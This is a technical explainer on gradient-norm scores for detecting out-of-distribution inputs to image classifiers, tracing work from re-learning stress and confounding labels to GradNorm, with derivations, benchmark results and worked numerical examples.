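# Parameter-gradient norm scores for out-of-distribution detection

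## Detecting unfamiliar inputs with a trained classifier

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that a trained classifier has no basis for labelling. A classifier learns a fixed list of classes from a training set. Inputs from the same distribution as that set are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from elsewhere, usually of a class missing from the list, are out-of-distribution (OOD). Parameter-gradient norm scores are one family of methods for telling the two apart. They judge how familiar an input is by the size of the derivative of some loss at that input with respect to the network's weights.

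The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives two cases where a missed OOD input does harm. A diagnostic system may label an unknown disease as one of the diseases on its list, and a driving system may act on a scene it cannot interpret instead of handing control to a person. Whether an input is ID or OOD depends more on its class than on its appearance. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of detection methods, points out that a blurred photograph of a dog is still ID for a classifier with a dog class. A sharp photograph of a car, however, is OOD for a classifier of animals.

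### Why an unknown input gets a confident label

The image classifiers in this literature all end in the same way. Their earlier layers turn the image into a feature vector h, a list of activations. A last linear layer with weight matrix W and bias b then computes z = Wh + b, which contains one number for each of the C classes. These numbers are the logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

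p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C))

The probabilities have to sum to one across the known classes, so the classifier cannot assign any probability to "none of these". A classifier of cats, dogs and horses will divide all its probability among those three classes even when the picture shows a teapot. The exponential also turns modest differences between logits into lopsided probabilities. With three classes and logits of 5, 1 and 0, the top class gets about 98%. Logits of 1, −3 and −4 give the same 98%, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, not their overall level.

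A network could still produce a nearly uniform output for strange inputs, but ordinary training does not optimize for this. It rewards high probability on the correct class for ID examples and does not constrain the logits for other inputs. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found that the predicted digit had an average probability of 91%.

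### Scores, thresholds and two ways of counting errors

A detector adds a score S(x) and a threshold to the classifier. It accepts the input as ID if the score reaches the threshold and flags it as OOD otherwise. In practice people set the threshold using only ID data, typically at the value that accepts 95% of it. Many methods retrain the classifier to make detection easier, but a post hoc detector computes its score from the existing classifier without changing it. This makes it useful to people who have downloaded a large network and lack the resources to train another.

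Two metrics dominate the comparisons. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores as more ID-like than a random OOD input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. FPR95 is the error rate at one particular threshold. Suppose a detector scores twenty ID and twenty OOD inputs, with higher scores meaning more ID-like:

| Score | ID inputs | OOD inputs |
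|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 10 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 15 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |

There are 400 ways to pair an ID input with an OOD input. The ten ID inputs that score 9 each outscore nineteen OOD inputs, the nine that score 6 each outscore fifteen, and the one that scores 2 outscores none. The ID input therefore scores higher in 325 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 81.25%. A threshold of 6 accepts nineteen of the twenty ID inputs, or 95%. It also accepts five of the twenty OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 25%.

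That calculation treats ID as the positive class. If OOD is the positive class instead, FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs. To catch nineteen of the twenty OOD inputs here, the detector must flag everything that scores 7 or less. Ten ID inputs fall in that range, so FPR95 becomes 50%, even though the detector and data are the same. AUROC stays at 81.25% because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel explain, swapping the positive class and reversing the sign of the score leaves every pairwise comparison unchanged.

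Papers differ on whether ID or OOD is the positive class. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021), which introduced the gradient score GradNorm, treats ID as positive. So does *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the benchmark, but Zhang and colleagues switched to OOD as positive for version 1.5. FPR95 figures from the GradNorm paper and OpenOOD v1.5 are therefore not comparable, even for the same network and images, though their AUROC figures measure the same thing. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) lists other studies that cite one another but use opposite conventions without saying so.

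### Baselines that need no gradient

Hendrycks and Gimpel's own detector, the simplest available, uses the largest p_k as its score, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP). It works better than the 91% on noise would suggest, because OOD inputs still tend to get somewhat lower probabilities than ID inputs, and a detector only needs the ordering to be right. They measured an AUROC of 96% with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, as ID and a mixture of scene photographs and noise as OOD.

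*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) uses information that softmax discards. Its Energy score is log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C)), the logarithm of the softmax denominator. This is the negative of the energy, with the sign chosen so that higher means ID. The two sets of logits above have the same softmax probabilities, but their Energy scores are about 5.02 and 1.02. In an example from the paper, a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number have softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but Energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. On a CIFAR-10 network, replacing MSP with Energy cut the average FPR95 over six OOD test sets from 51.04% to 33.01%, but raised the average AUROC only from 90.90% to 91.88%.

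The Mahalanobis score works on the features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector of each class over the training set, along with one covariance matrix that all classes share, and score an input by how close h lies to the nearest class mean:

M(x) = max over c of −(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

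The covariance Σ makes deviations count for more in directions where the training features vary little. Their full method also combines several layers and adjusts the input before scoring it. The method requires a pass over the training data, and scoring is slow. In *MOS*, Huang and Li (2021) measured 145.4 minutes for the Mahalanobis detector on 60,000 images, compared with 3.1 minutes for either MSP or Energy.

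### The test sets

Most experiments use either CIFAR or ImageNet as the ID data. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain 32-by-32-pixel images in 10 and 100 classes, respectively. The OOD datasets usually paired with them include SVHN (photographed house numbers), LSUN and Places365 (scenes), and Textures (close-ups of patterned surfaces). ImageNet-1k has 1,000 classes and much larger images.

Huang and Li argued that success on CIFAR tells one little about the larger problem. They trained the same architecture on growing subsets of ImageNet and watched the FPR95 of MSP climb from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with all 1,000. They then assembled four OOD test sets for ImageNet, which Huang and colleagues adopted for GradNorm:

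- iNaturalist: 10,000 photographs from 110 classes of plants
- SUN: 10,000 scenes from 50 categories, chosen for natural subjects such as forests and icebergs
- Places: 10,000 scenes from another 50 categories
- Textures: all 5,640 images of the collection

Huang and Li picked the classes by hand to avoid overlap with ImageNet. An "OOD" photograph may well contain an ImageNet object, and a detector that correctly accepts it is then marked wrong. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, examined the OOD sets commonly used for ImageNet and found severe problems in most of them. In some, more than half of the images contained an object from an ID class. They built a replacement, NINCO, and checked every image in it.

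OOD test sets also vary in difficulty. Zhang and colleagues separate near-OOD sets, which closely resemble the training data, from far-OOD sets, which clearly differ from it. For CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, both full of ordinary objects, and the far sets are MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN, Textures and Places365. ImageNet has a thousand varied classes, so it is hard to say which subjects are "near", and they instead sorted its OOD sets by how well existing detectors did on them. This put NINCO and SSB-hard (49,000 images from other ImageNet categories) in the near group, and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O in the far group. GradNorm's headline numbers come from four sets: iNaturalist and Textures, which are in the easier far group, and SUN and Places, which OpenOOD v1.5 does not use as OOD sets for ImageNet.

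### Gradients and the missing label

MSP, Energy and the basic Mahalanobis distance need only a forward pass, from image to logits. Training also uses a backward pass. It begins with a loss that compares the output p with a target distribution y over the classes, normally the cross-entropy:

H(y, p) = −Σ_k y_k log p_k

For a labelled example, y is 1 at the correct class and 0 elsewhere, so the loss reduces to minus the log of the probability on that class. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(y || p) = Σ_k y_k log(y_k / p_k), is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy of y. The entropy of a fixed target does not depend on the weights, so the two losses have identical gradients. Hendrycks and Gimpel had already tried the divergence between the softmax output and a uniform distribution as a detection score, without using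 gradients, and its results were close to those of MSP.

Backpropagation applies the chain rule from the loss back through the layers to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. These derivatives form the parameter gradient. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as one weight changes, and a training step moves the weights a short way in the direction opposite the gradient. Continuing the chain rule back to the image gives the input gradient, which has one entry per pixel value and describes how the loss changes when the image changes but the weights don't.

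ODIN, a well-known detector from 2017, uses the input gradient. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, first divide the logits by a temperature T, often 1,000, which flattens the softmax. They then nudge every pixel by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises the probability of the predicted class:

x̃ = x − ε · sign(−∇_x log p_max(x; T))

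The perturbation tends to raise the probability more for ID images than for OOD images. ODIN runs the perturbed image through the network again and takes the maximum softmax probability as the score. It uses the gradient only to perturb the image, and the gradient's size never enters the score. Huang and colleagues found that the perturbation brought no improvement in their ImageNet experiments and set ε to zero, so "ODIN" in those comparisons is MSP with a high temperature.

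A parameter-gradient score uses a norm to reduce the gradient, a long vector, to one number that measures its size. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value. For the vector (3, −4, 0), these norms are 7, 5 and 4. Many small entries can add up to a large L1 norm even when the L-infinity norm is small.

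The gradient also depends on the target y. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to logit k is p_k − y_k, so the label affects the gradient from the first step of the backward pass. For predicted probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the derivatives are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 if the first class is correct, with an L1 norm of 0.6. If the third class is correct, they are 0.7, 0.2 and −0.9, and the norm is 1.8, three times as large for the same image and network.

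A test input has no label, and for an OOD input none of the C classes would be correct. If we use the predicted class as the target, the L1 norm of these derivatives is 2(1 − p_max), which is equivalent to MSP, so an OOD input that the network confidently assigns to a class still looks familiar. To get information from the gradient that MSP doesn't provide, we have to choose a different target without knowing the class.

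## 2018 to 2020: large gradients as a sign that the network would have to relearn

The first parameter-gradient scores borrowed their reasoning from training. A training step moves the weights by an amount proportional to the gradient, so an example that the network already handles well barely moves them, while one that it handles badly moves them a lot. By the end of training, most ID inputs belong to the first group. An input unlike the training data should still demand a large change, so on this view OOD inputs have larger gradients than ID inputs. (GradNorm later reversed the ordering by choosing a uniform target.)

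### Re-learning stress

Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2018), in *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information*, treat the predicted class as correct because the true label is unavailable. Their loss is therefore −log p_max, and they call the size of its gradient "re-learning-stress". A large norm means the network would have to change a lot even if its prediction were correct.

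With this label, as shown above, the derivatives at the logits have an L1 norm of 2(1 − p_max), which adds no information to MSP. The gradient of the last layer's weights adds only the size of the feature vector h. Since z = Wh + b, the derivative with respect to the weight W_kj is (p_k − y_k)h_j, and the L1 norm over the whole matrix is 2(1 − p_max) · ‖h‖₁. Any other information must therefore come from earlier layers. To use those layers, Oberdiek and colleagues computed seven statistics of each layer's gradient: its L1 and L2 norms, minimum, maximum, mean, skewness and kurtosis.

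They tried to decide, without the true label, whether a prediction was right, and counted any prediction on an OOD input as wrong. They trained a small network, with three convolutional layers and one dense layer, on 60,000 handwritten digits from EMNIST and tested it on 200,000 others. They repeated this with ten random splits of the data. The OOD inputs were handwritten letters, CIFAR-10 photographs shrunk and converted to greyscale, and uniform random noise. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for separating correctly classified digits from each of the other groups. Entropy refers to the softmax output and is high when the probability is spread over many classes.

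| Score | Letters | Uniform noise | CIFAR-10 | Misclassified digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 87.62 | 92.95 | 99.13 | 97.82 |
| Entropy | 88.44 | 93.52 | 99.42 | 97.74 |
| L1 norm of gradient | 87.22 | 90.66 | 98.07 | 97.77 |
| L2 norm of gradient | 87.27 | 91.05 | 98.34 | 97.78 |
| LASSO on entropy and all gradient statistics | 89.34 | 93.86 | 99.23 | 97.75 |

The gradient norms match the simpler scores on misclassified digits but do worse on all three kinds of OOD input. Oberdiek and colleagues reached the same conclusion and hoped that combining the statistics would work better. The last row shows one combination, a logistic regression with an L1 penalty (LASSO). They trained it only on digits, with the network's own mistakes as the negative examples, and it beat entropy by about a point on letters.

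A small neural network given the same inputs did much worse. Its AUROC was 80.55% on a pool of five OOD sets, compared with 96.04% for entropy alone, and 56.09% on Gaussian noise, barely better than chance. Oberdiek and colleagues then added a few OOD examples, which they called "known unknowns", to its training set. Adding 200 images of uniform noise raised the pooled AUROC to 95.49%. Adding 200 CIFAR-10 images and 200 Omniglot characters as well raised it to 96.64%.

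That is 0.6 points better than entropy, and nearly all of the gain came from Gaussian noise, where the combined detector scored 98.17% against entropy's 94.36%. The combined detector was slightly worse than entropy on Omniglot and CIFAR-10, even though it had trained on examples of both. It was also worse on notMNIST (94.86% against 95.41%), a set of letters in computer fonts and the only non-noise OOD set it had not trained on. The experiment showed that a few OOD examples can turn a poor detector into a good one, but it gave little reason to prefer gradients to entropy.

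### Confounding labels

In *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Lee and AlRegib (2020) keep the idea of relearning but change the label. They treat each possible setting of the weights as a point in a space of models. A training step moves from one point to another, and the gradient's size measures how far. To measure that distance without a true label, they use a single artificial target, which they call a confounding label. It can have any number of 1s except exactly one, whereas an ordinary label has a single 1. Using one target avoids computing a gradient for every class, which takes more computation as the number of classes grows.

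They explain the purpose with a classifier of dogs and horses that is given an image with the unfamiliar label "car". If the image shows a dog, the network already has features to describe it and only has to connect them to the new label. If the image shows something else, the network also has to learn new features, so the total change should be larger. In their experiments, the label was a vector of all 1s, which names every class at once.

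Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022), in *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give another example, a network trained on the digits 0 to 8. They expect a handwritten 9 to require less change to the network than a photograph of a dog, because its strokes resemble those the network has learned. This sounds right, but the hypothesis then implies a weak signal for near-OOD inputs. That is a problem because the 9 belongs to an unknown class and is just as much OOD as the dog.

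Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) later named this reasoning the "Feature-Extraction Hypothesis" and tested it experimentally in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*

### Which loss, exactly?

Lee and AlRegib backpropagate the binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for images that can have several labels at once. It treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

J = −(1/C) Σ_k [y_k log s_k + (1 − y_k) log(1 − s_k)]

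Here s_k is the predicted probability of class k. The 2020 paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which does not change the gradient norm. With an all-ones label, the second term is zero, so J = −(1/C) Σ_k log s_k.

What this measures depends on how the logits become probabilities. If s_k were the softmax probability p_k, J would be exactly the cross-entropy with a uniform label. Its gradient would then equal that of the uniform-target loss KL(u || p), where u is the uniform distribution over the classes. Igoe and colleagues describe the method in this way and conclude that it shares its loss with GradNorm. But Lee and AlRegib compute their loss from the logits, and binary cross-entropy on logits normally passes each one through its own sigmoid:

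s_k = σ(z_k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_k))

*Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (Lee, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the same binary cross-entropy for a label that may combine several classes. The all-ones label requires a high output for every class, which is possible in principle with sigmoid outputs but not with softmax outputs, because softmax outputs must sum to one.

The two losses have quite different gradients. Under the sigmoid version, the derivative with respect to logit k is (σ(z_k) − 1)/C. It is always negative, so a training step would push every logit up, and its size measures how far class k falls short of a confident yes. Multiplying by the features gives the gradient for the last layer's weights:

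∂J/∂W_kj = (σ(z_k) − 1) h_j / C

Squaring the entries and summing over all k and j separates the features from the outputs:

‖∂J/∂W‖₂² = (1/C²) · ‖h‖₂² · Σ_k (1 − σ(z_k))²

The earlier logits 5, 1, 0 and 1, −3, −4 have the same softmax probabilities, but the sum on the right is 0.32 for the first set and 1.94 for the second. If the feature vectors are equal, the squared gradient norm is six times as large for the second set, whereas the uniform-target loss gives identical gradients for both. The sigmoid loss therefore depends on the overall level of the logits, as the Energy score does.

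This doesn't guarantee that OOD inputs get larger gradients. The all-ones label marks every class as present, so a confident prediction of one class contradicts it on all the others. For logits of 5, −2.5 and −2.5, which give a confident prediction, the squared differences between the sigmoid outputs and the label sum to 1.71. For three logits of zero, the flattest possible output, they sum to only 0.75. At the last layer, a typical ID input may well have a larger gradient than an OOD input that leaves the network undecided. The relearning argument is stronger for the earlier layers, where the network extracts its features.

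### The detector and its results

Lee and AlRegib computed the squared L2 norm of the gradient for each parameter set (the weights or the biases of one layer) and used the list of norms to describe the input. Instead of choosing a layer or setting a threshold on a norm, they trained a second network with two fully connected layers to tell ID descriptions from OOD ones. This detector can use a difference in either direction, so its success does not depend on OOD gradients being larger.

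For each pair of datasets, they pooled the gradients from the ID and OOD test images and used 40% to train the detector, 40% for validation and 20% for testing. The classifier was an 18-layer ResNet. The table gives AUROC in percent. The strongest competitor is the full, multi-layer version of the Mahalanobis method.

| ID | OOD | MSP | Mahalanobis | Gradient detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 88.30 | 97.10 | 99.84 |
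| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 90.06 | 99.68 | 93.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 92.79 | 99.86 | 99.86 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 81.50 | 95.05 | 99.79 |
| SVHN | Tiny ImageNet | 83.69 | 99.23 | 99.77 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 82.85 | 99.54 | 99.93 |

These were excellent results for 2020. The only clear loss was on CIFAR-10 against Tiny ImageNet. Both datasets contain images of ordinary objects, which fits the weakness suggested by the example of the handwritten 9.

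The same method also separated clean CIFAR-10 images from corrupted copies, with an AUROC of at least 99.87% for eight kinds of corruption at the mildest severity. These scores seem almost too high for the theory to explain, since a classifier should hardly need new features to represent a slightly blurred dog. The detector was trained on blurred images, so it seems more likely that it learned the traces that blurring leaves in the gradients. On a dataset of traffic signs, its AUROC was 50.20%, about chance, for the mildest noise and 94.81% for the most severe.

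### From relearning to "purview"

In a 2023 paper, Lee and colleagues described the hypothesis in more formal terms. They define a network's *purview* as the extra capacity it would need to represent an input that its training data did not prepare it for, and they measure it with the gradient. In their example, one network is trained on the digits 0 and 6 and learns features for curves. Another is also trained on 7s and learns features for straight lines and corners as well. Neither is trained on the digit 1, but the second already has a feature that describes it, so it should need less change. Their derivation assumes that the learned features are orthogonal and combine linearly, so it is better read as motivation than as a proof about real networks.

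They also asked whether gradients reveal anything that quantities that take less compute do not. They trained a ResNet on MNIST and recorded the loss and the size of the gradients and activations at several layers, for MNIST and five OOD datasets. The OOD gradients were clearly larger throughout the network, while the activations and losses overlapped. This is the most direct evidence for the relearning hypothesis. But the plots show averages over each class, which hide much of the overlap between individual images, and a detector has to classify images individually. MNIST also makes the task easy, since all the other datasets contain colour images.

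Lee and colleagues repeated the gradient measurements with networks trained on CIFAR-10 and then ImageNet, and the gap between ID and OOD shrank each time. They take this as confirmation, because a network with a wider range of features has less left to learn. But it also makes detection harder, because the signal weakens as the classifier's training data become more varied.

Their detection experiments covered 24 combinations of classifier, ID set and OOD set, and the gradient detector had the best AUROC in 17. It did worst where the two datasets were most alike. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as OOD, its AUROC was 85.78%, compared with 87.71% for plain MSP. On the same network, AUROC also fell from 99.90% to 92.23% when a reprocessed version of LSUN replaced the usual resized one, and from 96.88% to 89.02% for the corresponding versions of ImageNet. Some of the earlier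 success may therefore have come from differences in image processing.

A further experiment casts doubt on the importance of the confounding label. Lee and colleagues replaced the all-ones label with the predicted class and trained the detector as before. AUROC fell from 99.90% to 99.84% on SVHN, from 96.88% to 95.09% on ImageNet, and from 99.90% to 99.83% on LSUN. With a trained detector that used the gradients from every layer, the choice of label therefore changed AUROC by less than two points.

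### Learning the test set instead of unfamiliarity

The main objection to this work is that the detector is trained on the same kind of OOD data it is tested on. A detector trained on gradients from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, then tested on other images from those datasets, may only have learned to recognise SVHN. A deployed classifier will meet OOD inputs that nobody has collected in advance.

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) had already argued in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* that evaluating an OOD detector requires three datasets: the ID set, one OOD set for fitting the detector and a different OOD set for testing it. Across 308 such triplets, they found that the usual two-dataset evaluation overestimates performance because detectors overfit to the outliers used to fit them. Lee and AlRegib's 2020 results all come from two-dataset evaluations. The MSP baseline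 in their table was not fitted to any outliers, so the comparison with it is uneven.

Lee and AlRegib (2021) partly addressed this in *Open-Set Recognition with Gradient-Based Representations* by training the detector without any images from the unknown classes used to test it. They took six CIFAR-10 classes as known and four as unknown, then trained a classifier on four of the six and used the remaining two as stand-in unknowns to train the detector. The detector's AUROC on the real unknowns was 83.8%, compared with 67.7% for a softmax baseline and 89.5% and 90.3% for two specialised methods. Lee and AlRegib attributed the shortfall to the small number of stand-in classes.

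The system did better when the unknown images came from other datasets. With all ten CIFAR-10 classes as known and stand-ins again drawn from CIFAR-10, it had to name the right class for known images and reject images from ImageNet or LSUN. It got between 84.2% and 92.2% right, compared with 80.6% to 84.0% for the better of the two specialised methods. So the gradients carry some information that transfers to unseen datasets, and the 2020 results can't be entirely due to memorised test sets. The drop to 83.8% within CIFAR-10 suggests this information is much weaker when the unknown images look like the known ones.

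Adversarial images, which are deliberately altered to make the classifier fail, show a similar limit. In the 2023 paper, Lee and colleagues trained a detector on one type of attack against a ResNet and tested it on six others. It scored above 90% on the five that resembled the training attack, but only 60.50% on the sixth, which turns images into negatives. A detector trained on that sixth attack reached 90.15%.

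In the harshest test, Huang and colleagues reproduced the 2020 method on ImageNet while comparing it with GradNorm. They gave the detector uniform noise as its only OOD training data and then tested it on photographs. Across their four OOD sets, its average FPR95 was 70.15%, against 54.70% for GradNorm, and its average AUROC was 78.27%, against 86.31%. On iNaturalist, which contains photographs of plants, its AUROC was 72.30%, against 90.33% for GradNorm. The noise-trained detector did better on Textures, with an FPR95 of 43.39% against GradNorm's 61.42%, possibly because close-ups of patterned surfaces have something in common with noise, though nobody tested this.

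Huang and colleagues call this comparison fair, and it is in the sense that neither method was given real OOD photographs. But noise is about the least informative stand-in for plants and landscapes, and Lee and AlRegib never proposed training on it alone. The re-run therefore gives little evidence of how well the detector would do with varied OOD photographs. It does show that the near-perfect scores of 2020 depended heavily on the examples supplied to the detector, and that the gradient norms from all the layers were not enough by themselves for it to recognize unfamiliar images.

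## GradNorm in 2021: the score and its derivation

GradNorm, which Huang and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2021, doesn't need the second network that Lee and AlRegib had trained to interpret gradient norms. The score is one gradient norm from one layer, and computing it requires no labels or OOD data. A large gradient suggested an OOD input in the earlier method, but in GradNorm it means that the input is probably in-distribution. Both the formula and this reversal follow from a short calculation.

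### The algorithm

Take a trained classifier whose last layer computes z = Wh + b. To score an image:

1. Run the image through the network to get the feature vector h and the logits z.
2. Convert the logits to probabilities with p_k = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T). The temperature T is 1 by default.
3. Compute the uniform-target loss KL(u || p).
4. Backpropagate this loss to the last layer's weight matrix W, and no further.
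5. Add up the absolute values of all the derivatives in the resulting matrix. The sum is the score S(x).

With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, the sum in step 5 has about two million terms.

An implementation has to compute each image's gradient separately, because backpropagating the loss of a whole batch adds the images' gradients together. The Python library `detectors` computes the features for the batch with gradients switched off, then passes one feature vector at a time through the last layer. Its loss sums −log p_k over the C classes instead of averaging, which makes every score C times as large but doesn't change the ranking.

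### From the loss to a product

The entropy of the uniform distribution is log C, so the loss in step 3 is

KL(u || p) = −(1/C) Σ_k log p_k − log C

By the definition of softmax, log p_k = z_k/T − log Σ_j exp(z_j/T). The second term is the same for every class, so averaging over the classes doesn't change it:

KL(u || p) = log Σ_j exp(z_j/T) − (1/(CT)) Σ_k z_k − log C

The derivative of the first term with respect to z_k is p_k/T, and that of the second is −1/(CT). Together they give

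∂KL/∂z_k = (p_k − 1/C)/T

The derivative is positive for classes with more than a uniform share of the probability and negative for those with less. A training step on this loss would therefore make the output more uniform.

As with any other target, multiplying by the feature h_j gives the derivative for the weight W_kj:

∂KL/∂W_kj = (p_k − 1/C) h_j / T

Every entry of the matrix is a number that depends on the class multiplied by a number that depends on the feature. Such a matrix is called an outer product, and its absolute values sum to a product of two sums:

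S(x) = (1/T) · Σ_j |h_j| · Σ_k |p_k − 1/C| = U · V / T

The feature term U is the L1 norm of h, and the output term V measures how far the softmax output p is from uniform. Huang and colleagues derive the same product, but their output term is C times V as defined here, and they divide by C afterwards. Igoe and colleagues use half of V, which is the total variation distance between p and the uniform distribution, or the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one group of classes.

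Other norms factorise too. Writing q for the order of the norm, since p already stands for the probabilities:

(Σ_k Σ_j |(p_k − 1/C) h_j|^q)^(1/q) = (Σ_j |h_j|^q)^(1/q) · (Σ_k |p_k − 1/C|^q)^(1/q)

The L2 version of the score is the L2 norm of the features times the Euclidean distance from p to the uniform distribution. The L-infinity version is the largest feature times the largest deviation from 1/C, which for a confident prediction is p_max − 1/C. Huang and colleagues chose L1 because it performed best on average in their tests.

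The score leaves out the derivatives with respect to the bias b. Including them would change U · V to (U + 1) · V, which makes little difference when U is large. Using earlier layers would make the formula much more complicated, because their gradients also depend on all the weights between them and the output. At the last layer, U and V are both available as soon as the forward pass ends. Igoe and colleagues later used this to argue that the method doesn't need gradients.

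### An example with four classes

Suppose a classifier knows dogs, cats, horses and cows. A photograph of a dog produces the features h = (6, 3, 1), so U = 10, and the probabilities (0.94, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02). The deviations from 1/4 are 0.69 for the dog class and −0.23 for each of the others. At T = 1 the gradient matrix is:

| Class | Feature 6 | Feature 3 | Feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4.14 | 2.07 | 0.69 |
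| Cat | −1.38 | −0.69 | −0.23 |
| Horse | −1.38 | −0.69 | −0.23 |
| Cow | −1.38 | −0.69 | −0.23 |

The absolute values sum to 13.8. The product gives the same answer with less work: V = 0.69 + 3 × 0.23 = 1.38, and 10 × 1.38 = 13.8.

The classifier next receives two OOD inputs, a teapot and a wolf. The teapot activates the features less (U = 7), and the network assigns no class a high probability. The wolf activates them strongly (U = 12), and the network classifies it as a dog with high confidence.

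| Input | U | Probabilities | V | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 10 | 0.94, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 1.38 | 13.8 |
| Teapot | 7 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.40 | 2.8 |
| Wolf | 12 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.44 | 17.3 |

The teapot scores low on both terms, and a threshold of 10 would reject it. The wolf scores higher than the dog, so any threshold that accepts the dog also accepts the wolf. Multiplying the two terms can correct the detector's decision when one term is misleading, but not when both are.

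### Why the direction reverses

If the target were the predicted class, the L1 norm of the same layer's gradient would be 2(1 − p_max) · U. This is 1.2 for the dog and 8.4 for the teapot, so the unfamiliar input has the larger gradient, as the relearning argument predicts. With a uniform target, the dog has the larger gradient, even though the network, images and layer are the same.

The size of the gradient depends on how far the output is from the target. Training has pushed the output for a dog towards "dog", so the gradient is small if the target is also "dog". It is larger if the target is uniform, because nearly all of the confidence in "dog" then counts as error. The teapot's output is closer to uniform, so its gradient with the uniform target is smaller than the dog's.

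Huang and colleagues plotted both versions for their ImageNet classifier. ID images had larger gradients than OOD images when the target was uniform, but smaller ones when the target was the predicted class. The two groups also overlapped much more with the predicted-class target.

Igoe and colleagues present Lee and AlRegib's hypothesis and GradNorm's as opposites, but the two conflict only if "the gradient" means the same thing in both. Lee and AlRegib measured gradients across many layers and may have used the sigmoid loss instead of the softmax one. Their finding that OOD images had larger gradients across an MNIST classifier is therefore compatible with GradNorm's opposite finding for the last layer of an ImageNet classifier. But the relearning argument can't explain why GradNorm works, because GradNorm relies, like MSP, on the network being more confident on ID inputs, and also on those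 inputs having larger features.

Huang and colleagues point out that the uniform-target gradient equals the mean of the C cross-entropy gradients obtained by treating each class in turn as correct, which gives another way to see the reversal. For the dog photograph, the derivative at the "dog" logit is −0.06 if the label is "dog" and 0.94 if it is any of the other three. The average is 0.69 because three of the four derivatives are large and positive. For the teapot, the derivatives at the same logit are −0.6 once and 0.4 three times, so they partly cancel and average 0.15.

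V comes from this cancellation, so it matters that GradNorm averages the gradients before taking the norm. If the norms are taken first, the norm for label i is 2(1 − p_i) · U/T, and the average over all labels is 2(1 − 1/C) · U/T. This average doesn't depend on the probabilities, so the score ranks inputs by U alone. Igoe and colleagues tested this variant on six pairings of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, where its mean AUROC was 85.0%, compared with 90.6% for GradNorm.

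### When the output term stops helping

The deviations p_k − 1/C sum to zero, so the positive ones add up to the same amount as the negative ones. V is therefore twice the sum of the positive ones:

V = 2 · Σ (p_k − 1/C), over the classes with p_k > 1/C

V is largest when one class has all the probability, where it equals 2(1 − 1/C). That is 1.5 for four classes and 1.998 for a thousand.

If only one class has a probability above 1/C, V equals 2(p_max − 1/C), which ranks inputs exactly as MSP does. The way the remaining probability is divided doesn't affect V, so (0.94, 0.06, 0, 0) also has V = 1.38. For confident predictions, V therefore adds no information to the top probability, although Huang and colleagues say that one advantage of the uniform target is that it captures uncertainty across all the categories.

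With many classes, V also stays high for predictions that most people would not call confident. The table shows V for a classifier with 1,000 classes that divides its probability equally among some of them and gives the rest none.

| Classes sharing the probability | MSP | V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.998 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.996 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.98 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.8 |
| 500 | 0.2% | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0 |

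V is almost the same when a network splits its probability between two breeds of dog as when it puts it all on one. This is arguably good, since an image of a dog is ID whichever breed it shows. On ImageNet, V falls substantially only when a lot of probability is spread across the hundreds of classes that each hold less than 0.1%.

Because of this ceiling, U determines the order among confident predictions. Suppose two ImageNet inputs have top probabilities of 95% and 99%, with the rest spread thinly over the other classes. Their V terms are 1.898 and 1.978, a difference of about 4%, so the first input would score higher if its feature vector were 5% larger. The KL divergence has no ceiling. If the dog's probabilities sharpened to 0.9997 for one class and 0.0001 for each of the other three, the divergence would rise from 1.56 to 5.52, but V would rise only from 1.38 to 1.50.

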